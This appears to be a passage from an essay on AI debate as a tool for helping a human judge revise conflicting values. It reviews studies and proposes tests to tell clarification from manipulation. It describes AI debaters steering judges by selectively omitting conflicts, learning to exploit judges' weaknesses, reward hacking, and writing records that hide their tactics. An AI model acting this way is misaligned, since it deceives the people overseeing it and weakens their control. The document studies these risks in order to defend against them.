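Suppose the debater for screening opens by showing the judge that she can't consistently accept equality, the spending rule and her verdict for the patient. It recommends withdrawing the verdict, which it attributes to the patient's familiar face. If the debate stopped here, she would have seen only one conflict and one way to resolve it.

The debater for the patient replies that the judge could give up the spending rule instead. It asks her whether the hospital should stop somebody's chemotherapy halfway through if the money would save two people elsewhere. She thinks that would be wrong, but the spending rule seems to require it, so the repair she was about to make would leave her with another conflict.

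In the third turn, the debater for screening points out that the hospital promised the chemotherapy patient a full course of treatment but has promised the named patient nothing. The judge can add an exception to the spending rule for promises and still fund the screening.

The debater for the patient answers that its opponent wrote this exception to fit the case. It adds that the opponent has offered no reason why knowing who will die shouldn't matter, and has only given the judge's verdict an unflattering name.

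The judge now knows two ways to repair the inconsistency, has learned that she cares about promises, and has noticed that she nearly accepted a label in place of a reason. If she still withdraws her verdict, the decision is more her own than it would have been after the first turn, because she has rejected an alternative that a capable advocate presented.

She still has to think of some options herself, because the debaters raise only those that help one of them win. Denying equality would also lead her to fund the patient, but the debater for the patient has good reason not to recommend something that sounds monstrous. Neither debater suggested leaving the conflict in place, because neither would win that way. The judge with circular preferences has a similar problem. If one debater argues for the named patient and the other for screening, neither has a reason to tell her that reversing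 a single preference would put plan B first.

### What the opponent needs

The debater for the patient could help because it thought of the chemotherapy case in time. A weaker debater might have just repeated that the patient will die, and the judge would still have thought she had only one way to resolve the inconsistency. Irving and Askell expect misleading behaviour to remain a losing strategy only if the two sides are reasonably well matched.

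The opponent also needs enough turns and words to reply. If the debate had ended after three turns, nobody would have told the judge that the exception was ad hoc. Equal word limits may not be enough, because a debater can call a verdict biased in one sentence, while its opponent may need a paragraph to show that it isn't.

Finally, the judge has to follow both sides, and the debaters have to understand her. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which the lay judge misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't realise this and so never corrected her, and she decided that the lying debater was telling the truth. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. The debaters could misunderstand the hospital judge in the same way. If neither of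 them guesses what she means by "equally", they will spend the debate on a commitment she doesn't hold.

### A skill gap in numbers

A simple formula illustrates how the judge's own leaning and the debaters' skill might combine. The numbers are invented. Suppose one debater proposes a repair, and the judge adopts it with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *d*)))

Here *b* is the judge's own leaning towards the repair, and *d* is the proposer's advantage in skill, which is negative if the opponent is better.

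| Judge's leaning, *b* | Proposer's advantage, *d* | Chance that she adopts the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 38% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | −1 | 73% |

When the debaters are equally good, she is more likely to choose the repair she leans towards, though she still rejects it 38% of the time. She remains more likely to choose it as long as the opponent's advantage is smaller than her leaning. If the opponent is better by 1, for example, a leaning of 2 is enough but a leaning of 0.5 isn't. If she has no leaning, any advantage determines which repair she is more likely to choose.

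Debaters who are equal only on average protect her less. Suppose the proposer finds the better example in half of all debates and has an advantage of 2, and the opponent does in the other half. With a leaning of 0.5, she adopts the repair 92% of the time in the first kind of debate and 18% in the second, or 55% overall. This is closer to 50% than the 62% in the first row, so her own leaning has less effect on the outcome.

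The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of leaning. *b* includes both a conviction the judge has held for years and the effect of a photograph on the table, though a debater that talked her out of the photograph's effect would be helping her.

### Strong judges and weak judges

Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier of the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow arguments she couldn't have found on her own, and check whether they are consistent with each other and with facts she can look up. If she is biased but willing to adjust, the debaters have a reason to point out her bias. But if a weak judge enjoys having her bias confirmed, they have a reason to confirm it, and debate makes her judgment worse.

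From this they conjecture that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for judges below it, though they call this "only intuition". The range of ability between failure and success could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much from one question to another that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also didn't know whether people are above the threshold.

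In one experiment with model judges, debate appeared to amplify both true and false starting beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic, then had them judge debates on more specific claims about it. After the debates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among judges with the false one. In a separate test with three-judge panels, the changes before the judges conferred were larger, from 91.2% to 97.1% with the true belief and from 10.9% to 3.9% with the false one.

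By contrast, debate raised the accuracy of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it had the false belief (from 3.5% to 20.2%) and when it had the true one. These judges also differed in their starting beliefs, not in ability, and some may have stuck to a belief because their instructions told them to. The experiment therefore shows that debate can strengthen whatever belief a judge starts with, but it doesn't test for a threshold.

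It is also hard to say what makes a judge strong on a question of value. A strong judge of factual questions is right more often, but for the hospital fund we would have to go by how the judge handles arguments, such as whether she asks for a second repair or notices when a word has changed its meaning. She could do all this well and still have no leaning for debate to amplify.

Irving and Askell point out that people can't usefully debate a question if the judge has nothing to check their claims against, as when only the debaters saw how a coin landed. The hospital judge can check claims against her own commitments, but those commitments may change during the debate, partly because of the claims she is checking.

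### Model judges on subjective questions

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used 145 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Four language models debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge.

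The researchers first asked each debater for its own view several times. They then described the judge to it as a character likely to hold the opposite view, and asked which side it would prefer to argue. Debaters switched to the judge's presumed side much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. The researchers described this character only to the debaters, and told the actual judge to be objective. The result shows which side models choose when they think they know the judge's views, but not whether that choice helps them win.

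Competition between debaters can fail because both may give the same answer. If a judge shows her sympathy for the patient, both debaters might argue for the patient, unless one expects to win with the less popular answer. This couldn't happen in the 2025 experiment because the researchers assigned the opposing side to the other model.

Carro and colleagues also measured the effect of unequal chances to reply. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all but one of the match-ups. The second speaker could respond to the first speaker's latest argument, and its own last argument went unanswered. In the hospital example, the debater for the patient had this advantage. The researchers also ran debates in which both sides wrote each round at the same time, which removes the advantage.

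Skill also affected who won those simultaneous debates. GPT-o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 61% of the time, with each model arguing both sides equally often. The researchers estimated the models' strength with the Elo formula used in chess, which has the same form as the formula above but uses a different scale. They estimated that GPT-o3 was 199 points ahead of Gemini, which converts to a *d* of about 1.15. If the hospital judge leaned towards a repair by 0.5 and Gemini argued for it against GPT-o3, she would adopt it only 34% of the time. This figure combines a measured skill gap with an invented leaning, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

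The model judge's own leaning seems to have been much stronger than 0.5 on most questions. Across the 24 simultaneous judgements for each question, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Coin flips would average about 58%. Carro and colleagues suspect the judge's prior beliefs caused this. Some sides were probably also easier to defend. For example, one dilemma asked whether a judge should take a bribe. Neither side is that easy to defend in the hospital case, so skill would probably matter more there.

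All four models in the study won more often when they argued for their own view, which raises a problem for the idea of matched debaters. Two copies of one model are equally skilful, but they also share the same views, so the copy that argues for the shared view may have an advantage. If a company's training made a model favour screening, debates between its copies would tilt towards screening. Another possible explanation for the result is that debaters arguing for their own view were often arguing for the judge's view as well, since language models often agree about dilemmas. That would also fit the finding that another model, when it compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' views, preferred the ones that went against the debater's own view.

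A study from May 2026 changed the judge's standards instead of the debaters. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, had an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" argue about whether free will exists. An adjudicator scored each side of every exchange for logic and for ethics, then combined the scores using weights that the researchers had set. To see how much the weights can matter, suppose that one exchange received these invented scores:

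| | Logic | Ethics | Combined, logic only | Combined, equal weights | Combined, ethics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Defender | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The arguments are the same in every column, but the challenger wins in the first, ties in the second and loses in the third. In the experiment, the Empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator used logic alone or gave weight to both logic and a duty-based ethics. When the adjudicator used only the ethics, the Supernaturalist came out ahead, though the arguments were similar. Giovannelli and Kent ran each setting ten times, with the same model (o4-mini) in every role. They tested only one topic, free will, which is an odd subject to judge by ethics alone.

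Still, the hospital judge could face the same difficulty. She may favour the debater that exposed her inconsistency if she rewards logical consistency, or the one that stands by the patient if she rewards loyalty. No researcher has set how much weight she gives each standard, so the debaters will argue about which one she should use, and the more skilful debater may win that argument too.

### What human judges have been asked

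Researchers have mostly given human judges factual questions. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2022 study in which people who read AI-written arguments for different answers did no better on a hard multiple-choice test than people who didn't. Later experiments were more encouraging, but many used models as judges. In one from the AI company Anthropic, model judges answered questions about a story correctly 76% of the time after debates between models trained to be persuasive, compared with 54% without debate. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the magazine that many real questions lack the clearly right or wrong answers that these tests had.

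Some newer experiments have used human judges and more contentious subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges questioned two AI debaters over three rounds, but they still decided only whether factual claims were true.

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues involved 507 people in five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or talked to an AI system, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic.

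| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI system arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance, and the single adviser had no detectable effect. This somewhat supports the argument from competition. But the percentages for debate correspond to 38 correct answers before and 53 after, from 92 people, and guessing could produce 53. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

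People who were confident after a debate were also more likely to be right. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% had chosen the true statement, compared with 61% of everyone who had read a debate on the statement in question. This doesn't offer the same reassurance to a judge who feels confident about the hospital fund, because nobody can count how often such confidence about values is correct.

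*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) examines values more directly. 120 judges from university debating teams rated AI-written and human debates without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-5.4's debates highest for clarity about values, but preferred human debates for their focus on a central value in 74% of the comparisons that included a human debate. The judges assessed how the debaters used values, but weren't asked whether their own values had changed, which is what we would need to know about the hospital judge.

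### Persuasion by AI and by human experts

A hospital might hope to protect the judge by having a human expert answer the AI debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would work. In the paper's first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the persuaders' effects with that of a chat about a neutral subject.

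| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

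Nobody argued against the persuader in any of these conversations, so they don't show that an AI debater could steer the judge despite an equally capable AI opponent. They do suggest that a human opponent would often be outmatched.

The size of the gap depended on how much the AI system could write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Equal limits on length and time could therefore protect a judge, at least against the advantage of writing more and replying faster.

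Writing more seems to have made the AI more persuasive because it let the AI make more claims. The unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12, and persuaders who made more claims generally changed people's minds more. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. An opponent could point out the false claims, but it would need enough space to do so.

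It is less clear what this means for a debater that works by exposing conflicts. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI system to persuade with information. Among the human persuaders, those who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who said they relied on facts. This comparison groups three approaches together and relies on the persuaders' own accounts, so it provides little evidence about Socratic questioning.

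Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI system's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By contrast, Rokeach's students still ranked equality higher after 15 months. If the hospital judge's new view faded as the policy opinions did, that would be reason to doubt that the debate had uncovered something she had wanted all along, but the hospital would already have spent the money.

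### What training for wins rewards

Training debaters to win strengthens whatever tends to win the judge's decision, which may help the judge on factual questions. Quanta Magazine reports that when a group at New York University trained debaters this way, non-expert judges became better at recognising the truth.

Even on factual questions, the record is mixed. According to Carro and colleagues' 2026 review of earlier work, debaters trained on mathematical problems with a weaker model as judge became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on feedback from an AI model and found that debate reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task properly. One set of instructions in that study told the judge to ignore persuasive language and decide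 only whether the answer to a mathematical problem was correct, but nobody could give the hospital judge an equivalent instruction.

A debater can recommend one consistent repair over another without saying anything false, so its opponent may have nothing to refute. Training would then reward the debater for learning which conflicts to raise with a particular judge and which repairs she tends to accept. It might learn that she abandons a verdict once someone calls it a gut reaction, or that she defends whatever she said first, so the order of the questions matters. Its opponent would learn the same things, and the two could end up evenly matched and very good at steering her without either being rewarded for finding a repair she would still endorse a month later.

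Training needn't turn out this way. Irving and Askell expect debaters to learn either to help a judge or to exploit her weaknesses, depending on the judge. If she regularly rejects ad hoc exceptions and asks how else she could resolve the inconsistency, debaters will win more often by offering her reasons and alternatives.

To help her, though, the debaters have to know what she believes. When the hospital judge explains what she means by "equally", an opponent can more easily correct a misunderstanding, but both debaters also learn which arguments are likely to persuade her.

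## Tests that separate clarification from manipulation

Suppose the debater for screening tells the judge only true things, and the conflict it shows her is real. It has noticed two conflicts among her commitments. Equality and the spending rule together imply that the fund shouldn't treat the named patient, but she thinks it should. They also imply that the hospital should stop another patient's chemotherapy if the money would save two people elsewhere, but she thinks the hospital should finish it. The debater mentions only the first conflict, because it expects her to resolve it by withdrawing her verdict about the named patient.

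| Conflicts she knows about | What she could give up to be consistent |
|---|---|
| The named patient | Equality, or the spending rule, or the verdict for the patient |
| The named patient and the chemotherapy | Equality, or the spending rule, or both the verdict for the patient and the verdict on chemotherapy |

If the judge knows about only one conflict, she sees that she must give up one commitment to fund the screening. If she knows about both, she sees that she must give up two, while dropping the spending rule alone would still resolve both conflicts. The debater has made screening look easier to accept than it is, without saying anything false. Whether that is manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

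### Accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. One treats it as influence that bypasses reason, another as trickery, and the third as pressure.

Taken literally, bypassing reason requires something like subliminal advertising. The selective debater hasn't manipulated the judge in that sense, because she hears an argument and thinks about it. Under looser versions of the test, it seems that it has. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the person reasons perfectly well. The debater seems to fit this description, because it chose its conflict for the effect on her decision and left out an equally good reason on the other side. It also seems to fit Michael Klenk's account, in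 which a manipulator negligently disregards whether its method shows the person reasons for doing what it wants. That describes a system trained only to win, which gives good reasons only when they help it win. But if the judge's commitments leave the choice open, her reasons don't favour any one repair, and it is harder to say what the debater led her away from.

On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief, an unfitting emotion or misplaced attention. In an early version, Noggle suggested that attention is faulty when a person dwells on something less relevant to her choice. The debater's silence may encourage the judge to believe that her verdict for the patient is the only commitment that causes trouble, even though nobody told her so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*,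 give a similar example, in which someone tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about recent crashes that really happened. Defenders of this account disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or the manipulator only has to think it is. If the debater sincerely regards the chemotherapy as irrelevant because the hospital promised to finish it, it might manipulate her on the first view but not on the second.

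Pressure accounts give less reason to call the debater manipulative. In their typical case, a doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. The debater doesn't threaten the judge, though it could exploit her embarrassment at having contradicted herself. On Noggle's recent "Mistake Account", pressure is manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgement. This would apply to the judge if she withdrew her verdict to end an awkward exchange while still thinking that the patient had the better claim.

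Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The judge knows that both debaters want to win and hears everything they say, but she doesn't know what the debater for screening left out. On this account, that debater manipulates her as long as she can't easily discover the omission, and stops manipulating her once its opponent raises the chemotherapy. The account has trouble with guilt trips and nagging, which are seldom hidden but which most people call manipulative.

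Carroll and Chan's paper is about AI systems, and it breaks manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The zero-sum reward gives the debater an incentive to influence the judge. The debater has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as planning how its choice of conflict will affect her decision, and they stress that this makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. Covertness depends on the opponent, as before. Harm is the hardest to establish, because we would have to decide whether the judge is better or worse off than she would have been without the debater's influence, and that is what the debaters are arguing about. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring program would then count as manipulative for choosing exercises that help a student learn.

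The fault seems to lie in how the debater selected the conflict, since nothing else it did is objectionable. The debater could reply that it had to mention some conflict first, but this doesn't excuse choosing one to get a particular repair. People defend nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, in the same way, arguing that a cafeteria must put something at eye level, so it may as well be the fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people. He still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door so that she misses her interview.

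Manipulation may also be harmless in some settings, such as games, where few people object to misdirection. A debate is a game between the debaters, but the judge isn't playing against either of them, and she has to live with the values she ends up with.

### What AI companies' rules say

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) says the company won't allow people to use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". This rule most obviously applies to a customer who deploys a model against somebody else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* gives the document a wider purpose that includes defining how models follow instructions and respect users' freedom. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks models to be honest and helpful and to avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or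 deceptive".

None of these phrases settles the case of the selective debater. A rule against deception covers it only if leaving out the chemotherapy counts as deceiving the judge. A rule against manipulation covers it on Gorin's account, but probably not if manipulation means pressure. For debate, a developer could write a more specific rule, such as one requiring debaters to mention any conflict they know of that counts against the repair they recommend. Debaters would then be doing part of their opponents' job, but the judge would be protected if an opponent missed the conflict.

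### Disclosing the influence

An influence that works only because it is hidden should weaken when the judge learns about it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to pursue a harmful objective using manipulative tactics. After the third exchange, 238 of the participants began to see labels that named the tactic in a reply and the hidden incentive behind it. Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation.

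| | Shift towards the chatbot's objective | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Labels | 3.3 points | 10.7 points |

The labels removed most of the shift in ratings but did not affect confidence. People who had largely resisted the chatbot gained about as much confidence in their ratings as people whose ratings it had shifted. A judge's growing confidence in her repair is therefore weak evidence of how she came to it.

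The labels may also have removed legitimate influence. They told people that the chatbot was manipulating them, which is a reason to discount everything it says. Nobody in the experiment saw such labels attached to honest advice, and an honest debater might lose just as much influence if a warning appeared beside its arguments.

To apply the test in a debate, a developer could make each debater record which conflicts it considered and why it chose the one it raised. The developer would show the record to half the judges and compare how the two groups resolved the conflict. Smith and colleagues' chatbot had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and they used those recorded choices as their labels. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model given the same task barely agreed with them. But a debater trained to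 win could learn to write records that make its choices look innocent. Its opponent could disclose the debater's tactics instead, but the opponent gains by calling every good argument a trick.

The test can also mislead in both directions. A sound argument may stop persuading the judge when she learns that the debater picked it to win. And some influence persists despite a warning. Teng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had told them about the bias.

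Asking the judge whether she noticed the influence can't replace a test for manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that participants rated manipulative and neutral AI agents similarly, and treats this as a sign that the manipulation was covert. But similar ratings show that participants didn't hold the influence against the agent, not that they failed to notice it. People can also be partly aware of influence. One person who tried an early version of Smith and colleagues' labels had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how."

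A better version of the test would tell the judge about the chemotherapy, which the debater left out, and ask her to decide again. It would not comment on the debater's motives. If she still withdraws her verdict for the patient, the omission didn't cause her to withdraw it. If she changes her mind, she does so because of her own commitments, whereas a warning about the debater might have changed her mind only by making her suspicious.

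### Asking the judge whether she approves

A month after the debate, the hospital could ask the judge whether she approves of the change in her view. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users of recommender systems how they would like to be in future and what they think of changes that have already happened. But suppose the debater for screening has persuaded her that the number of people helped matters more than whether she can picture them. She will now judge the change by that standard, so she will probably approve. If the debater for the patient had won, she would probably approve of that change as well.

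*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same research group, develops this problem through the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly without guilt and endorses what the assistant did, although this would have horrified her at the outset.

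Their formal model gives a person a cognitive state, *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, that scores the AI system's actions. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every state the person could reach. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially rates at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates them at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises this total will convert him, although he didn't want it to.

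Using only the person's original standard avoids rewarding such a conversion, but it can lock in whatever she happened to think at the start. A therapy chatbot that relied on a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging his unhealthy patterns of thought. The hospital judge's original standard isn't usable because her opening commitments conflict, so every repair, including the one she would have chosen alone, goes against at least one of them.

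Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve. Each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, considers personal decisions, such as whether to adopt a child. He treats himself as a group of selves with different values and decides on behalf of the group. The judge could likewise take into account the values of both her earlier and later selves. But someone would have to decide how much weight each self gets, and the selves may disagree about that too.

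### Legitimate changes in values

Bob's case looks like manipulation partly because of the details of the story. The same scores would also fit a man who at first dislikes something worthwhile and comes to love it. We therefore can't judge from the scores alone whether the change was acceptable, and have to look at how it came about.

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, begins a longer argument that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others aren't. One of her examples is Clara, who thinks honesty means not knowingly saying false things and later decides it also means not misleading people in other ways. Clara could have refined her idea of honesty differently, such as by deciding when white lies are acceptable. Ammann counts a development as genuine value change only if it could have taken another path. Otherwise, it is better understood as the unfolding of a value the person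 already had in latent form.

By this standard, the hospital judge's repair is a genuine change, rather than a discovery of what she wanted all along, if a different debate would have led her to a different repair. That doesn't make it illegitimate. Ammann argues that people can't have views in advance about every situation they will meet, so they have to form new values as they go. The judge may never have thought about a patient known only by a case number, and a debate can help her form a view about one without wronging her.

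On a natural reading, the legitimacy of a change in a judge's values depends on how far she directed it and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. We can observe this without deciding whether her new values are better than her old ones. We can check whether she asked for other ways to resolve the inconsistency, whether she could take back a concession once she saw where it led, and whether she had time to think before the next argument.

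The selective debater shows where this criterion is insufficient. The judge could have stopped it at any time but had no reason to, because she didn't know about the chemotherapy. To direct a change in her values, she needs to know the alternatives.

Her approval of the method would mean more than her approval of the result. Before the debate, the hospital could ask her whether a debater may mention only the conflicts in her values that help it win. Afterwards, it could ask again using a description that doesn't name the sides. If she says no both times, her later satisfaction with the screening doesn't make the debater's conduct acceptable to her. A debater could still persuade her to lower her standards for debaters, but it would have little occasion to do so in an argument about a hospital fund.

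### Measuring how long the change lasts

Durability is the easiest thing to measure. The hospital asks the judge about the fund again after a week, a month and a year, preferably in new words and without mentioning her earlier answer. The idea is that a view forced on her will fade once the pressure stops, unlike one she discovered herself.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest the opposite. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people talked with a language model that acted as a thinking partner, without naming any values or arguing for anything. Their value priorities still shifted about as much as in experiments designed to change values, but the shift had receded by the next task. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot secretly argued for a stricter or more lenient verdict, and the change in people's ratings of how immoral the acts were had not faded two weeks later. Teng and colleagues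 note that when people conform to other people's views, the effect usually disappears within about three days.

The two experiments measured different things, so we can't compare their effects directly. But the covert persuasion had a lasting effect, while the effect of the conversation without an agenda was brief. People can also form a lasting view by giving reasons for an answer they never chose, as happened in the clipboard experiments. And a real clarification can fade because the judge forgets the argument. If she returns to her old verdict after a month, the hospital should remind her of the conflict before concluding that the debate had misled her.

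### Changing the order or the opponent

The order in which conflicts are raised can by itself change which commitment people give up, so a debate could test a judge's repair to her values by raising the same conflicts in a different order. If she ends up with the same repair, the order didn't cause it, though something common to every order still may have.

If the judge resolves the inconsistency differently when the order changes, then the order mattered, but that isn't enough to establish manipulation. A random order may steer her just as far as one a debater chose, even though the experimenter who drew it had no plan for her. To show manipulation, we would also need evidence about why that order was chosen, which the debaters' records might supply.

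A related test is whether an equally skilled opponent could have moved her just as far the other way. An experimenter would assign similar judges at random to one of two debates. The stronger debater would argue for screening in one and for the patient in the other. If each side wins when it has the stronger debater, skill is deciding the outcome. If screening wins both times, something in the judges or the arguments favours it.

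This test has a serious flaw, because a clever speaker can talk people out of things they have good reason to believe. Suppose a debater clears up the judge's confusion about what "equally" means. That help isn't manipulation just because a gifted sophist could have confused her again. The test is fairer if both debaters must follow the same rules, such as making only true statements and raising only real conflicts. Even then, a repair can win from both sides because it is easier to put into a slogan, and a model may argue better for the side it already favours.

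### Ways of presenting the repairs

Some of these problems become less serious if the debaters don't control how the judge first sees her options. Once she has confirmed her commitments in her own words, a separate program could list every minimal repair (one that gives up no more than it has to). If the named patient and the chemotherapy are both included, the list has three entries, as in the table at the start. Both debaters would add the conflicts they know about before the program draws up the list, so that neither could hide a drawback by staying silent.

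The list isn't completely neutral, because its length depends on how the commitments are worded and it can't include every qualified version of each one. The program should shuffle the entries so that the same repair doesn't always come first. It should also show what each repair implies for the fund and for at least one other case, so that the judge doesn't accept a principle merely because it gives the answer she wants today.

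She could then set a baseline by privately choosing a repair, and saying how sure she is, before either debater recommends one. If she later changes her choice, the hospital can see which argument came just before the change and ask her what was wrong with her first answer. A drawback of choosing early is that people tend to defend what they have already said. Hiding her choice from the debaters would at least stop them from tailoring their arguments to it.

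The list should also let the judge leave the conflict unresolved, because she may have good reason to keep both commitments. But in a zero-sum game, a draw is better than a loss, so a debater that expects to lose will try to persuade her that the question is too hard. One remedy is to let only the judge raise this option. Another is to ask a debater that recommends it to say what would settle the question, such as a fact about the screening programme or a second meeting with the patient's doctors.

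### Two hundred judges and two orders

A hospital that wanted to check its debates for order effects could use separate judges, none of whom would remember an earlier round. Suppose 200 people accept equality, the spending rule and the verdict for the patient. The hospital assigns each of them at random to one of two orders, and records which commitment they give up. To keep the example simple, everyone makes a minimal repair. These results are invented:

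| When the question about the patient comes | Give up the verdict (screening) | Give up the spending rule (patient) | Give up equality (patient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| First | 45 | 50 | 5 |

Screening has 70% support in one group and 45% in the other, a difference of 25 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.068

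so the 95% margin is about 13 points either way. The true effect of order is probably somewhere between 12 and 38 points. Almost nobody gives up equality in either order, which suggests that the debate is really between the spending rule and the verdict.

How many people does the order affect? Let *c* be the share who would choose screening only when the patient comes last, and *d* the share who would choose it only when the patient comes first. Everyone else would choose the same plan in both orders. Taking the percentages at face value,

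*c* − *d* = 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25

If *d* is zero, the order decides the outcome for 25% of people. Whatever the order, another 45% choose screening and 30% choose the patient. But *d* could be as high as 30%, with *c* at 55%, and then the order would decide the outcome for 85%. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each person goes through only one order. Equal support in both groups wouldn't prove that order had no effect either, because shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

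The hospital can still use the result. A majority favours screening in one order and the patient in the other, so the hospital shouldn't present either majority as what people want. If support for screening had instead been 80% and 72%, the 8-point difference would have been within the margin of about 12 points, and screening would have won in both orders. The hospital could then fund screening if it had decided in advance to act only when the same plan wins in both orders.

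These tests do not show whether a particular judge would have changed her mind. From the results, she would know how far to trust this kind of debate on this question, and she might reasonably ask to hear the other order before deciding.

### A Socratic assistant

The program that lists the repairs could also question the judge. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a similar assistant in a 2020 paper on artificial intelligence as a Socratic assistant for moral enhancement. They rejected systems that decide moral questions using values their designers built in. They also had doubts about systems that take a user's values as given and work out what she should do, because she would do little of the moral thinking herself. Their assistant would help her reason better and leave the conclusion to her. It would supply facts, ask what she means by a word, point out faulty logic and remind her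 of limitations such as tiredness.

The assistant has one clear advantage over a debater: nobody rewards it for getting the judge to resolve an inconsistency in a particular way. It could ask about the chemotherapy and the named patient in the same conversation, and it would lose nothing if the judge kept both verdicts.

A single assistant would still have to choose its questions, because the judge has many commitments and limited time. An assistant that always begins with the number of lives saved will lead people to different conclusions from one that begins with promises. Its training may have given it such a habit without anybody intending it. With two debaters, the opponent has a reason to point out a slanted question, but with a single assistant nobody does. The judge may also trust the assistant more because it seems impartial, and so examine its questions less carefully.

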